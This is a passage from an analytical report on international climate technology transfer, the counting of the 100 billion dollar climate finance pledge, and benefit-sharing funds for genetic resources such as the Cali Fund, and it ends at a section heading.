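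The Clean Development Mechanism transferred more technology than the Climate Technology Centre and Network could, because buyers wanted its credits. It shrank when European demand for them collapsed. The price of a credit fell from more than 20 euros in 2008 to less than 1 euro at the end of 2012, which left developers little reason to start new projects.

Patent records cover a longer period and all routes of transfer. If a Japanese company patents a battery in Brazil, it probably plans to sell, make or license it there. *Invention and Transfer of Climate Change–Mitigation Technologies* (Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and colleagues, 2011) used such filings to trace 13 kinds of technology from 1978 to 2005. About 73 per cent of the inventions that crossed a border went from one rich country to another, and 22 per cent went from rich countries to emerging economies, especially China. More than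 a decade after the convention, technology still went mostly to countries with customers and factories, and very little reached the poorest countries.

### Solar panels and batteries

China's solar industry relied on a great deal of technology transfer, but hardly any of it came through Article 4.5. *Innovation and International Technology Transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2011) found that Chinese companies got the technology mainly by buying production equipment from foreign manufacturers that were competing to sell it, and by hiring Chinese executives and engineers who had studied or worked abroad. The founder of Suntech, an early leader, had earned his doctorate in Australia. Germany provided many of the first customers by guaranteeing a high price for solar electricity, and Chinese local governments and banks helped finance the factories.

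By 2022 China had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels, according to the International Energy Agency's *Solar PV Global Supply Chains*. The cost of electricity from large new solar plants had fallen by about 90 per cent since 2010. The price of battery packs fell from more than 1,000 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about 115 dollars in 2024.

Poorer countries bought solar panels without waiting for a fund. Pakistan imported 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, according to the research group Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2025*, mostly because households and factories wanted to escape expensive, unreliable grid power. Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, reports in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) that renewables made up more than 85 per cent of the power capacity added worldwide in 2025,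 and that over 90 per cent of new renewable projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil-fuel alternatives.

The treaties helped somewhat, though indirectly. Germany subsidised solar power partly to meet its climate goals, and investors in China could expect other governments to do the same. Public money was essential throughout, but governments spent it on their own markets and factories, for their own reasons, and developing countries benefited from the lower prices. The technology reached those countries by a different and much faster route than negotiators had imagined in 1992.

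Cheap imports do not give a country everything that technology transfer was supposed to provide. Pakistan can install solar panels but makes few, and one country now dominates the supply. This dependence is milder than dependence on a hosted AI model, because a panel keeps producing electricity for decades even if its maker stops selling.

### Belém and Antalya

In 2023 governments agreed to set up a technology implementation programme under the Paris Agreement, and they settled its details at the Belém climate conference in November 2025. The programme is meant to strengthen support for technologies that developing countries have chosen as priorities (UNFCCC, *Belém Technology Implementation Programme*, decision 18/CMA.7). It will include a global discussion every year from 2027 and a meeting of ministers in November 2028. The Centre is to help countries prepare projects that a bank or fund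 could finance.

The new programme's funding clause "invites" developed countries to provide support, and even the secretariat's work depends on available funds. This is weaker than the 1992 wording, under which a named group of countries "shall" provide support, and the 2015 wording, which kept "shall" but named no group. The older duties remain in force, but the programme adds no new duty to pay.

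Developing countries did win a longer programme. Developed countries wanted it to last two years, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' positions. It will instead run until a review in 2034. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, called the Centre's new functions and the rules for choosing its host the "true breakthrough". In a separate paper, Third World Network asked for adequate and predictable funding for the Centre, which negotiators had not secured at Belém.

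The question of who should pay for the Centre came up again in June 2026, when negotiators in Bonn prepared a decision on its host. They agreed that UNEP should continue, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026) called a bright spot in a difficult session. The draft, UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), gives UNEP five years, with two possible renewals. It contained two options on funding. The first would have had the Centre draw on many sources and invited countries "in a position to do so" to contribute. The second, which developing countries argued for, called for "adequate, predictable and sustained" resources, but it only invited developed countries to provide them and named no sum.

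Governments confirmed the host at the Antalya conference in November, but they did not agree on the main political text, the Antalya Pact. The EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected it, and it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, blame the EU for the collapse but also report that governments adopted seven decisions on technology. Countries can adopt institutional decisions like these even when they agree on little else, partly because the decisions don't commit anyone to pay.

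### Why nobody stopped complying

Developing countries have complained for three decades that the promised finance and technology did not arrive, but none appears to have formally suspended a duty under Article 4.7. Raman (2026), in *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*, reports that the G77 and China were still arguing at Antalya that the global response requires support from developed countries.

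For most of that time developing countries had little to withhold, because neither the convention nor the Kyoto Protocol required them to cut emissions. Their main duty was to report on their emissions and policies, and the convention attached a working condition to it. Article 12.5 let a developing country wait for finance before the three-year deadline for its first report began to run. Many reports came late, but a missing report from a small country did little harm to a rich one.

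Under the Paris Agreement every country sets its own target, so a government that doubts the promises of support can choose a modest one. Many developing countries publish two targets, one that they will meet alone and a more ambitious one that depends on support. This could give them leverage, but withholding the extra effort may hurt them more than it hurts the donors. India said in 2022 that it would get about half of its power capacity from non-fossil sources by 2030 "with the help of transfer of technology" and cheap international finance. It reached that share in 2025 because solar power had become cheap and India wanted the electricity. Holding back to punish donors for not paying would have left India without useful power stations.

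Article 4.7 may have reduced what developing countries had to do, although it didn't increase what they received. They have cited it, along with rich countries' greater responsibility for past emissions, when resisting new duties. In 1995 governments agreed that the talks leading to Kyoto would introduce no new commitments for developing countries.

A conditional clause protects recipients only if they can withhold something that the payers badly want and the recipients can do without. China and India might have had this leverage by refusing to cut emissions, but both had strong reasons of their own to build clean energy. Most other developing countries emit too little for such a threat to matter. The ozone treaty has a very similar clause, but developing countries had agreed to phase out specific chemicals on a timetable, and rich countries needed them to keep to it.

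## How the 100 billion dollar climate pledge was counted

In 2009, rich countries pledged to mobilise 100 billion dollars a year for developing countries by 2020. Unlike the technology articles in the climate treaties, which contain no figures, this pledge could be checked against a sum and a deadline. By the OECD's count, rich countries first reached that amount in 2022. The charity Oxfam estimates that even in 2024 their help was worth no more than about 45 billion. The OECD and Oxfam both work mainly from donors' own records, so they disagree more about what should count than about what donors did.

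### What the pledge left open

On 17 December 2009, at the Copenhagen climate conference, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced American support for the 100 billion dollar goal on the condition that all major economies, above all China, act on their emissions and let others verify this. The OECD describes the goal as set "in the context of meaningful mitigation action and transparency on implementation". The money was therefore partly a payment for cooperation, as AI benefits would be under the proposals described earlier. Governments later extended the goal to 2025.

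Under the Copenhagen Accord, the money could come from public and private sources. Negotiators did not decide whether loans, which borrowers repay, would count in full, or how much of a private investment a government could claim to have mobilised. According to *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a paper for Oxfam by Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), there is still no agreed definition of what counts.

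The climate convention calls for "new and additional" money, but governments never agreed on a baseline, so a donor could relabel existing aid as climate finance. In 2023 Britain began counting a fixed share of its humanitarian aid to the most vulnerable countries this way, along with more of its payments to development banks. Its aid watchdog calculated that such changes added about 1.7 billion pounds towards a target of 11.6 billion without any extra spending. Save the Children's *Reduced fiscal effort, tall claims* asks why a government that can meet its target this way would protect its payments to dedicated climate funds.

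The pledge was also collective. Unlike a system of assessed contributions, it did not set each donor's share of the 100 billion dollars, so no single country could be shown to have broken it.

### The OECD's count

The OECD has tracked the goal since 2015 at the request of donor governments. It adds up public money, export credits (government-backed loans and guarantees that help a donor's companies sell abroad) and the private investment that public money helped to attract. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2022* and, for the last two years shown, from Argus Media's summary of the 2026 update.

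| Year | Public finance | Export credits | Private finance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 37.9 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 52.4 |
| 2014 | 43.5 | 1.6 | 16.7 | 61.8 |
| 2015 | 42.1 | 2.5 | no figure | no figure |
| 2016 | 46.9 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 58.5 |
| 2017 | 54.1 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 71.6 |
| 2018 | 62.5 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 79.9 |
| 2019 | 63.4 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 80.4 |
| 2020 | 68.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 83.3 |
| 2021 | 73.1 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 89.6 |
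| 2022 | 91.6 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 115.9 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 5.6 | 22.9 | 132.8 |
| 2024 | 101.6 | 4.6 | 30.5 | 136.7 |

By this count, donors delivered 83 per cent of the pledge in the target year. They passed 100 billion dollars two years late, in 2022, helped mainly by a sharp increase in development banks' climate lending that year. If the count had included only public money, they would have reached the goal in 2023.

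The OECD credits rich countries with only part of what the development banks lend, because developing countries also own shares in the banks. In 2024 that part was 50.5 billion of 71.3 billion dollars, according to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024*. The OECD also leaves out private investment that had no public support, and it divides the credit when several public lenders back the same project. But an investor who joins a publicly backed solar farm might have built it without that backing, and no accounting rule can fully settle whether they would have. Many donors also report money when they commit it rather than when they pay it.

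The total is a poor measure of who benefits. Low-income countries received 9.6 billion dollars in 2024, about 7 per cent of the total, and a quarter went to adaptation to climate change, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Figures for 2025, the pledge's last year, will not be available before 2027.

### How Oxfam reaches a third of that

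Kowalzig and colleagues estimate how much donors gave up, using three steps. They do not dispute the OECD's arithmetic.

1. They count private investment, export credits, guarantees and shareholdings as zero, because the investor expects the money back with a return.
2. They reduce projects that are only partly about climate. Donors label each project according to whether climate is a principal or a secondary aim. If one climate goal is a secondary aim, Oxfam counts 30 to 50 per cent of the money, and if climate is a principal aim it counts 85 to 100 per cent. It makes no such reduction for development banks, which report only the climate part of a project.
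3. They count grants in full but loans only by their grant element, the part of the loan that amounts to a gift.

Oxfam's estimate for 2024 is 33 to 45 billion dollars. The table compares the OECD's figures with the top of Oxfam's range, in billions of dollars.

| Channel, 2024 | OECD | Oxfam, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments directly | 43.9 | 28.0 |
| Development banks | 50.5 | 11.3 |
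| Climate funds and other international bodies | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Export credits | 4.6 | 0 |
| Private investment | 30.5 | 0 |
| Total | 136.7 | 44.7 |

Development banks account for 39 billion of the 92 billion dollar gap between the totals, and private investment and export credits account for another 35 billion. How loans and private money are counted therefore matters much more than how green a project is judged to be.

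For 2022, the first year in which the OECD found the goal met, Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report* put the true value of the finance at 28 to 35 billion dollars. Oxfam's figure is the better measure of generosity, but it is a harsh test of the pledge. Donors promised in 2009 to mobilise private money as well as to give public money, so counting the private money as zero holds them to a promise they did not make. Recipients could fairly reply that they had expected help and not debt. A government deciding whether to trust a similar promise could therefore conclude that donors delivered anywhere from about 30 per cent to more than 100 per cent of what they pledged.

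### One loan, counted several ways

Suppose a donor lends 100 million dollars for 20 years at 1 per cent interest. The borrower repays 5 million of the principal each year, plus interest on what it still owes. Its annual payments fall from 6 million in the first year to 5.05 million in the last, and total 110.5 million. Counted at face value, the loan is 100 million dollars of climate finance, even though the donor gets back more than it lent.

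The grant element takes account of the fact that money repaid in 20 years is worth less than money today:

grant element = 1 − (present value of repayments / amount lent).

The present value of each payment is the payment divided by (1 + d) once for every year until it is due, where d is the discount rate. If the donor itself borrows at 4 per cent and adds 1 point for the risk of default, d is 5 per cent. The first payment is then worth 5.71 million today and the last only 1.90 million. All twenty payments together are worth 69.8 million, so the gift is 30.2 million.

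The OECD's rules for foreign aid set the discount rate d at 7 per cent for a lower-middle-income country. At that rate the repayments are worth 59.7 million and the gift rises to 40.3 million, although the payments themselves don't change. Oxfam objects that the official rates are higher than what lending costs most donors. The difference is largest for Japan, whose government borrows very cheaply. Kowalzig and colleagues estimated that the average grant element of Japan's concessional climate loans in 2024 was 42 per cent, compared with 70 per cent by the OECD method. Across all the donors they could assess, the average was 34 per cent by their estimate and 48 per cent by the OECD method.

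If climate were only a secondary aim of the project, Oxfam would count 30 to 50 per cent of the 30.2 million dollars, or 9 to 15 million. A donor that counts such projects in full could still report 100 million.

A loan's cost to the lender can also differ from its value to the borrower. A country that would otherwise have to borrow at 9 per cent gains about 48 million from this loan. Oxfam's model suggests that the World Bank's main lending arm made a small profit on its ordinary climate loans in 2024, yet a borrower with poor credit may have saved a lot by taking one. It is reasonable to count such a loan as no effort by the lender, but it should still count as help to the borrower.

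### What happened to the American pledges

The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026) lists a United States pledge of 2 billion dollars, all of it paid, for a delivery rate of 100 per cent. The United States had promised 6 billion, but the list no longer includes the money that the country cancelled.

| Date | Event | Promised so far, in billion dollars | Paid so far, in billion dollars |
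|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Barack Obama pledges 3 billion | 3 | 0 |
| January 2017 | Obama leaves office after paying 1 billion | 3 | 1 |
| April 2023 | Joe Biden pays another 1 billion | 3 | 2 |
| December 2023 | Biden's government pledges 3 billion for 2024–27 | 6 | 2 |
| February 2025 | Donald Trump's government cancels the unpaid 4 billion | 6 | 2 |

The US payment to the Green Climate Fund in 2023 was its first in six years (NRDC, *U.S. Delivers for the Green Climate Fund and the World’s Most Vulnerable*, 2023). An American president can announce a pledge, but Congress controls the money, and Republicans held at least one chamber after both announcements. In 2025, the US cancelled its pledges in one letter from the Secretary of State to the UN Secretary-General (Mathiesen, *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund*, 2025).

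In January 2026 the United States left the Green Climate Fund and gave up its board seat (Green Climate Fund, 2026). Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect that month, and its exit from the climate convention is due in February 2027. Democratic members of Congress who visited the Antalya conference in November 2026 spoke of returning. One of them, Yassamin Ansari, predicted that the country could resume a leading role only under a Democratic president from 2029, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

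Britain signed an agreement for its pledge of 1.62 billion pounds, which the United States never did for its second pledge, but the signature did not protect the money. *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reported that the British government cut the pledge to 815 million in May 2026. A Conservative government had made the pledge, and a Labour one halved it while reducing the whole aid budget. The GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026) called this breach of a signed agreement unprecedented in the fund's history. Britain had paid 655 million by the end of July, which is 40 per cent of the original pledge or 80 per cent of the reduced one.

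Most other donors have paid what they pledged. In the fund's 2019 round, which the United States skipped, contributors pledged 9.87 billion dollars and have delivered 9.85 billion in cash or promissory notes, which the fund can cash later. Even in the 2014 round, contributors delivered about 90 per cent of the total pledged, a total that includes the full American pledge. Voluntary pledges to this fund were quite reliable overall, but a large part of the money depended on American elections.

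### Whose share was missing

The 100 billion was never officially divided among countries, so researchers proposed their own divisions. *A fair share of climate finance?*, a 2021 study by the London institute ODI, divided it among 23 rich countries by national income, population and emissions since 1990, and found that only Germany, Norway and Sweden were paying their share. A 2022 analysis by Carbon Brief used historical emissions alone and put the American share at about 40 billion dollars a year. The United States provided 7.6 billion in 2020. Canada and Australia provided a little over a third of their shares, and Britain about three-quarters. Japan and France exceeded theirs, though mostly with loans.

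These results depend on how each country's share is calculated. A country that industrialised early owes more if emissions are counted from 1850 rather than from 1990, and none of the donors had agreed to either rule. But the American shortfall is too large for a different formula to remove. Sweden has paid the Green Climate Fund about 2.2 billion dollars over three rounds, more than the United States, which has over thirty times as many people.

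A fair-share study can embarrass a government but can't oblige it to pay. France's representative on the fund's board argued in June 2026 that rich countries have a duty to provide climate finance in general, not to pay into this fund, according to notes in GCF Watch's *Daily Updates* (2026). That position is legally arguable, and it allows each fund to be underfunded without any donor admitting a breach.

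### The 300 billion dollar successor

At the Baku conference in November 2024, governments set a new climate finance goal of at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also used much weaker language to call on "all actors" to raise climate finance from all sources to 1.3 trillion dollars a year.

Governments agreed that all of the development banks' climate finance can count toward the goal, including the part that developing countries' shareholdings support. Adding that part to the 2024 figures, along with the private investment it attracted, raises the total from 137 to about 164 billion dollars. This brings rich countries about 27 billion dollars closer to the goal without their paying anything extra.

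Kowalzig and colleagues point out that the decision does not specify how much of the 300 billion dollars developed countries must provide by "taking the lead". It is also unclear whether voluntary finance from countries such as China counts towards the total or comes on top of it. Donors can choose whether to report the grant element of their loans, so a loan can still count at face value. The first official assessment of progress is due in 2028.

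Meanwhile donors have been cutting foreign aid. Oxfam projected that planned cuts would reduce public climate finance to between 73 and 79 billion dollars in 2025. In April 2026 the Global Environment Facility raised 3.9 billion dollars, its lowest total in 20 years, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026).

### What the shortfall did to trust

Recipients have repeatedly said that the missed deadline damaged trust. At the Glasgow conference in 2021, all governments noted "with deep regret" that donors had not reached the goal. After the Baku decision, India's negotiator called the new goal an optical illusion. According to GCF Watch, Pakistan's member told the Europeans at the Green Climate Fund's 2026 board meeting, "Don't tell us that you are donors, you are debtors." Ansari, the American congresswoman, acknowledged that her country had lost its partners' trust.

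Such statements are weak evidence on their own, because a government that wants more money has a reason to say it feels betrayed. If developing countries had lost trust, they should also have behaved differently, for example by refusing agreements they would once have signed, but there is little clear sign of this. They stayed in the Paris Agreement after donors missed the 2020 deadline, while the largest donor economy left. At Antalya, according to Chatterjee and Kung, many of them were ready to accept the final political text despite its weakness on finance, and it failed because of a dispute that was mainly about fossil fuels.

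They may have stayed for other reasons, such as wanting to be present when others decide on aid. Some may also have chosen more modest emissions targets because they doubted the money would come, but nobody can observe the targets they would otherwise have set.

The clearest change in behaviour is a demand for firmer rules. At the Green Climate Fund's 2026 board meeting, Ghana's member, speaking for African countries, asked for an arrears policy that would treat unpaid contributions as overdue instead of letting them drop off the list. The board postponed the discussion to its next meeting.

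## Company payments for genetic resources

The biodiversity treaties are meant to raise money from companies as well as governments. Under them, a drug company that makes a medicine from a rainforest plant should share its gains with the country that provided the plant. The newest fund built on this idea, the Cali Fund, opened in February 2025, and its designers mentioned a possible income of 1 billion dollars a year. By October 2026 companies had paid it 7,085 dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

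### The bargain of 1992

Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity in May 1992, and it now has 196 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). Before the convention, collectors mostly treated wild plants, seeds and microbes as free to take. The American company Eli Lilly, for example, made two cancer drugs from the rosy periwinkle, a plant native to Madagascar, and owed the country nothing.

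The convention replaced free collection with an exchange. Under Article 15, each state controls access to its genetic resources, meaning useful material containing genes from plants, animals and microbes. Users need the state's consent and must agree terms with it. The state should try to make access easy, and all members must take measures aimed at sharing profits and research results fairly. Under Article 16, countries that provide genetic resources should also get the technology that uses them, even if it is patented, but only on agreed terms that respect the patent. Article 19 requires members to take "all practicable measures" to give these countries a part in biotechnology research and priority access to its results. The climate convention's technology article has almost the same wording, and both obligations are equally hard to breach.

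However, the biodiversity convention, unlike the climate treaties, gave developing countries a right to refuse, so a country that doubted it would be paid could deny access to its plants.

The United States, which has the world's largest biotechnology industry, is the only UN member that has not joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it in June 1992, arguing that the text threatened biotechnology patents and gave donors too little control over their money. Bill Clinton signed a year later, and some large drug and biotechnology companies supported ratification after his administration offered an interpretation of the text that protected patents. A Senate committee approved the convention by 16 votes to 3 in 1994, but Republican opposition kept it from reaching a vote of the full Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority.

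Hopes for the exchange rested partly on a 1991 deal in which the drug company Merck paid Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute about $1 million for samples and promised royalties on any resulting drug. No drug from the deal is known to have reached the market. The institute later ran short of money and handed its collections to the state.

### One sample, from permit to payment

In 2010 governments added the Nagoya Protocol, which turned the convention's general duties into a procedure. Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to test the resin of a tree in Madagascar. It applies to Madagascar's national authority for a permit. If local people have rights over the tree, or told the company what the resin does, they have to agree as well. The company and the authority then negotiate a contract, which might give Madagascar 20,000 euros at the start and 1 per cent of the sales of any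 resulting product. The authority registers the permit on an international website, where it becomes a certificate that other countries recognise.

In France, European law requires the company to keep its papers and to declare, before it sells a product, that it obtained the resin legally. This check is the protocol's main advance, because officials in Madagascar cannot inspect a laboratory in Lyon. If a face cream goes on sale eight years later and earns 3 million euros a year, Madagascar receives 30,000 euros a year. But most samples never become products, so Madagascar will probably receive only the initial 20,000 euros.

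Few countries have used the procedure much. India's environment ministry reported in November 2025 that 34 of 142 countries had issued certificates. India had issued 3,561 of the 6,311 certificates, and France came second with 964. A certificate records permission, not payment, and many cover university research that will never earn anything.

Nobody publishes a reliable world total of these payments, but some national cases show the scale. India's biodiversity authority has distributed more than 1 billion rupees, about 12 million dollars. Much of this came from sales of red sanders, a valuable timber, and had little to do with genetic research. In South Africa, the rooibos tea industry agreed in 2019 to pay the San and Khoi peoples 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive, in recognition of their traditional knowledge of the plant. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, or about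 700,000 dollars.

Ethiopia did much worse from teff, its staple grain. Researchers regarded its 2005 contract with a Dutch company as a model. Andersen and Winge (2012), in *The Access and Benefit-Sharing Agreement on Teff Genetic Resources*, found that Ethiopia received about 4,000 euros and a small research project before the company went bankrupt in 2009. The company's directors had already moved the valuable parts of the business to other companies, which had no contract with Ethiopia.

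Scientists complain that the rules obstruct research with no commercial purpose. In *When the cure kills* (2018), Prathapan, Pethiyagoda and colleagues argued that fear of "biopiracy" had made it hard for biologists to collect and exchange specimens, even in their own countries, and 172 other scientists from 35 countries endorsed the article. The protocol tells governments to simplify access for non-commercial research, but officials hesitate, partly because a university can later pass a discovery to a company. The evidence of harm consists mostly of scientists' own accounts, and no one has a good count of abandoned studies. But if a country that earns little from permits also loses research on its own species, that is a real loss.

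Brazil found a partial remedy in 2015, when it replaced prior permission with online registration for most research, which lets scientists start work sooner. It asks companies for 1 per cent of net revenue from a finished product, so they pay nothing until the product earns money.

### Genetic data without the sample

Scientists can read an organism's genetic code and store it digitally. Negotiators call this data digital sequence information, and anyone can download much of it (John and Chandrashekar, 2026, *Why digital genetic data debate matters to India’s farmers and researchers*).

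Suppose a researcher sequences the genes of a microbe from a Kenyan hot spring and uploads the sequences to GenBank, the American government's free database. A company in Boston finds a gene there for an enzyme that would work well in washing powder. It orders a copy of the gene from a firm that makes DNA for perhaps 100 dollars and uses yeast to produce the enzyme. Because the company has taken nothing out of Kenya, it has probably needed no permit and signed no contract.

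Governments disagreed about whether the company would owe Kenya anything. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that Japan and Switzerland maintained in 2018 that genetic resources were physical and did not include sequence data, while the African Group wanted to address the data under the Nagoya Protocol. The convention's definitions refer to "material", which favours the Japanese and Swiss reading. But under that reading, companies would owe less and less as laboratories replaced physical samples with sequence data.

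Charging for each sequence would have been difficult anyway, because a laboratory may compare one gene with millions of others and nobody can say which of them led to the product. Scholz and colleagues (2021) found in *Myth-busting the provider-user relationship for digital sequence information* that more than half of the public sequences with a known country of origin came from the United States, China, Canada and Japan. Payments by origin would therefore have sent much of the money to countries that were not asking for it. In 2022 governments chose a common fund instead.

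### What the Cali Fund asks for

Governments agreed on the fund's first rules at a 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) lists sectors that may benefit from the data, including drugs, cosmetics, food supplements, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Companies in these sectors do not have to pay if they make no direct or indirect use of the data. Public universities and databases are also exempt.

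A company that uses the data should pay if its three-year averages exceed at least two of three thresholds. It can pay 1 per cent of its profits or 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The table applies the rule to an imaginary cosmetics company.

| Measure | Threshold, in million dollars | Imaginary company, in million dollars | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 20 | 15 | No |
| Sales | 50 | 80 | Yes |
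| Profit | 5 | 6 | Yes |

The company passes two thresholds, so it should pay either 60,000 dollars based on profit or 80,000 based on revenue. It would presumably choose 60,000. The two methods give the same result when profit is 10 per cent of revenue, so companies with thinner margins pay less if they pay on profit. In the earlier example, the Digital Solidarity Fund's levy would have taken an eighth of the vendor's profit on a contract, whereas the Cali Fund asks for a hundredth of this company's profit.

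The company is not obliged to pay even that. Under the decision, companies "should contribute", and the rates are "indicative". A stronger verb would have made less difference than it seems, because decisions under the convention are addressed to governments, and only national law can compel a company to pay. The more important weakness is therefore that governments are only "invited" to encourage companies in their territory to contribute.

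At least half of the money should support needs that indigenous peoples and local communities have identified themselves, with the money going through governments or through institutions that these groups choose. This share applies "where appropriate" and subject to national law, so a hostile government could still obstruct it. The rest should mainly help developing countries conserve nature and learn to produce and use genetic data. Contributions also cover the fund's running costs.

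### What companies have paid

The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) lists one deposit of 1,000 dollars into the fund, 7 dollars of interest and a 10-dollar fee, which left 997 dollars at the end of 2025. The fund had not paid any money to recipients.

Two more companies paid in 2026. By 20 October the fund had received 7,085 dollars in total: 5,000 from the British firm Prozomix, 1,000 from TierraViva AI, also British, and 1,085 from the Belgian firm E-BIOM. Two other companies had pledged a further 3,571 dollars. A company exactly at the thresholds for sales and profit would owe 50,000 dollars a year by either method, about seven times what the fund has received. On these figures, no company above both of those thresholds can have paid in full.

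Juliette Landry of the French research institute IDDRI told AFP (via The Straits Times) that the small sum was not enough to call the mechanism a failure, since governments could still create the conditions for companies to pay. Twenty months is a short time for a new fund, but companies could have paid from the first day under the 2024 rules, and thousands of them use the data.

### The Yerevan conference

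The 2024 rules left the final thresholds, the rates and the formula for dividing the money to the next conference, which met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Much was still undecided three days before it ended. In the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the president asked ministers whether the fund should start operating at once or wait for better rules, and whether companies should calculate their payments on everything they sell or could choose to count only products that use the data.

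Under the second option, the imaginary cosmetics company's payment would fall from 60,000 dollars to 12,000 if a fifth of its sales and profits came from products based on genetic data. That seems fairer to a company with only one such product. However, somebody would have to check which products used the data, and only the company would have the records.

The president's draft decision, titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* like its predecessor, postponed most of this. It kept the rates as indicative, sent the study on thresholds to a later meeting and asked for more opinions on payments by product. It also proposed a new working group, if funding could be found, and left the allocation formula to the next conference, in 2028. Until then, the fund could pay out only if it had collected 150 million dollars, about 21,000 times what companies had paid by October. To reach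 that sum in one year, 2,500 companies would each have to pay as much as the hypothetical company.

The draft's main incentive for companies to pay was a certificate, available on a trial basis until 2028. Under the 2024 rules, a company that pays has met its duty for that year to share money from the data the fund covers. But the draft asked governments what they would need to do to give the certificates legal effect, so a company that paid now could not be sure how much protection it would get.

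Governments approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), so the adopted rules probably follow the draft closely. The closing press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), announced nearly 2 billion dollars of new biodiversity funding from sources other than the Cali Fund, which it did not mention.

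### The plant treaty's longer experience

Seed companies have had a similar arrangement for much longer. The plant treaty, formally the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, took effect in 2004. It gives breeders access to seed collections of 64 crops and forage plants under one standard contract, so they don't have to negotiate with each country. Money from the seeds they develop goes to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports farmers and crop conservation in developing countries. The United States joined the treaty in 2017 but has not joined the biodiversity convention.

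The contract is binding, but it seldom requires payment. A company that sells a new variety owes 0.77 per cent of its sales if it stops others from using the variety for further research and breeding. Otherwise, payment is voluntary. Patents usually restrict such use, but the plant breeders' rights common in Europe allow it, so many companies never owe anything. A new variety can also take ten years or more to develop, which delays any payment.

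Breeders began using the contract in 2007. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization announced the first payment from a company's seed sales only in 2018, when the Dutch vegetable breeder Nunhems paid about 119,000 dollars for ten varieties. The treaty's members had hoped to raise 116 million dollars for the fund between 2009 and 2014 but raised far less, nearly all of it from governments and public bodies. Norway contributes 0.1 per cent of the value of the seed sold in the country each year, so its taxpayers cover a charge that seed companies might otherwise have paid.

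In 2013 governments began negotiating a reform. Companies would subscribe and pay a small percentage of their seed sales every year, whether or not a particular variety came from the treaty's collections. Annual payments would have removed the long wait for a product and the need to trace each seed. In return, companies would get access to more crops. But governments disagreed about the rates, the treatment of sequence data and whether to open more collections before the money was certain. Talks broke down in 2019, and the meeting in Lima in November 2025 also ended without agreement on the reform package.

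The plant treaty's record suggests that time alone may not be enough for the Cali Fund. After more than a decade, the treaty's fund still depended on government contributions despite its binding contract, because most users could comply without paying.

### Why companies hold back

The simplest reason for not paying is competition. Landry points out that a company may well ask why it should pay when its rivals do not. Large drug companies would also owe the most. One with 50 billion dollars of revenue and 10 billion of profit would owe at least 50 million dollars a year, whereas a small biotechnology firm can earn some goodwill by paying 1,000 dollars.

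Companies also fear having to pay twice. The 2024 decision leaves national laws on access and benefit-sharing in force, so a country could still demand its own payment from a company that had paid the fund. Developing countries fought for this protection. Ramakrishnan (2024) writes in *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* that India obtained amendments in the last hours of the Cali conference that helped developing countries preserve their sovereign rights. A country like India, which already collects money under its own law, would lose by giving up that law for a share of an empty fund. But as long as countries can charge separately, companies that pay the fund are less certain that they won't have to pay again.

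Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations told AFP that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and relies on "inaccurate assumptions about how data is used in the discovery of medicines". The second objection may be fair when applied to a charge on total revenue, because a drug can depend much more on chemistry and clinical trials than on any gene sequence, but it is a weaker reason for paying nothing. Companies that use the data could have based their payments on the products concerned, or paid a smaller sum while they argued for better rules, as three small firms in effect did.

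Some companies want safeguards on how recipients spend the money, while civil society groups want safeguards for those who provide the genetic resources. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance, a network of such groups, warned that the mechanism must not become another way to extract and sell the South's genetic resources without consent or fair benefit-sharing. It asked for providers to have a real say in how others produce and use the data. These groups see the empty fund as support for the suspicion that companies accepted the mechanism mainly because it left the data free.

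### How open databases removed the leverage

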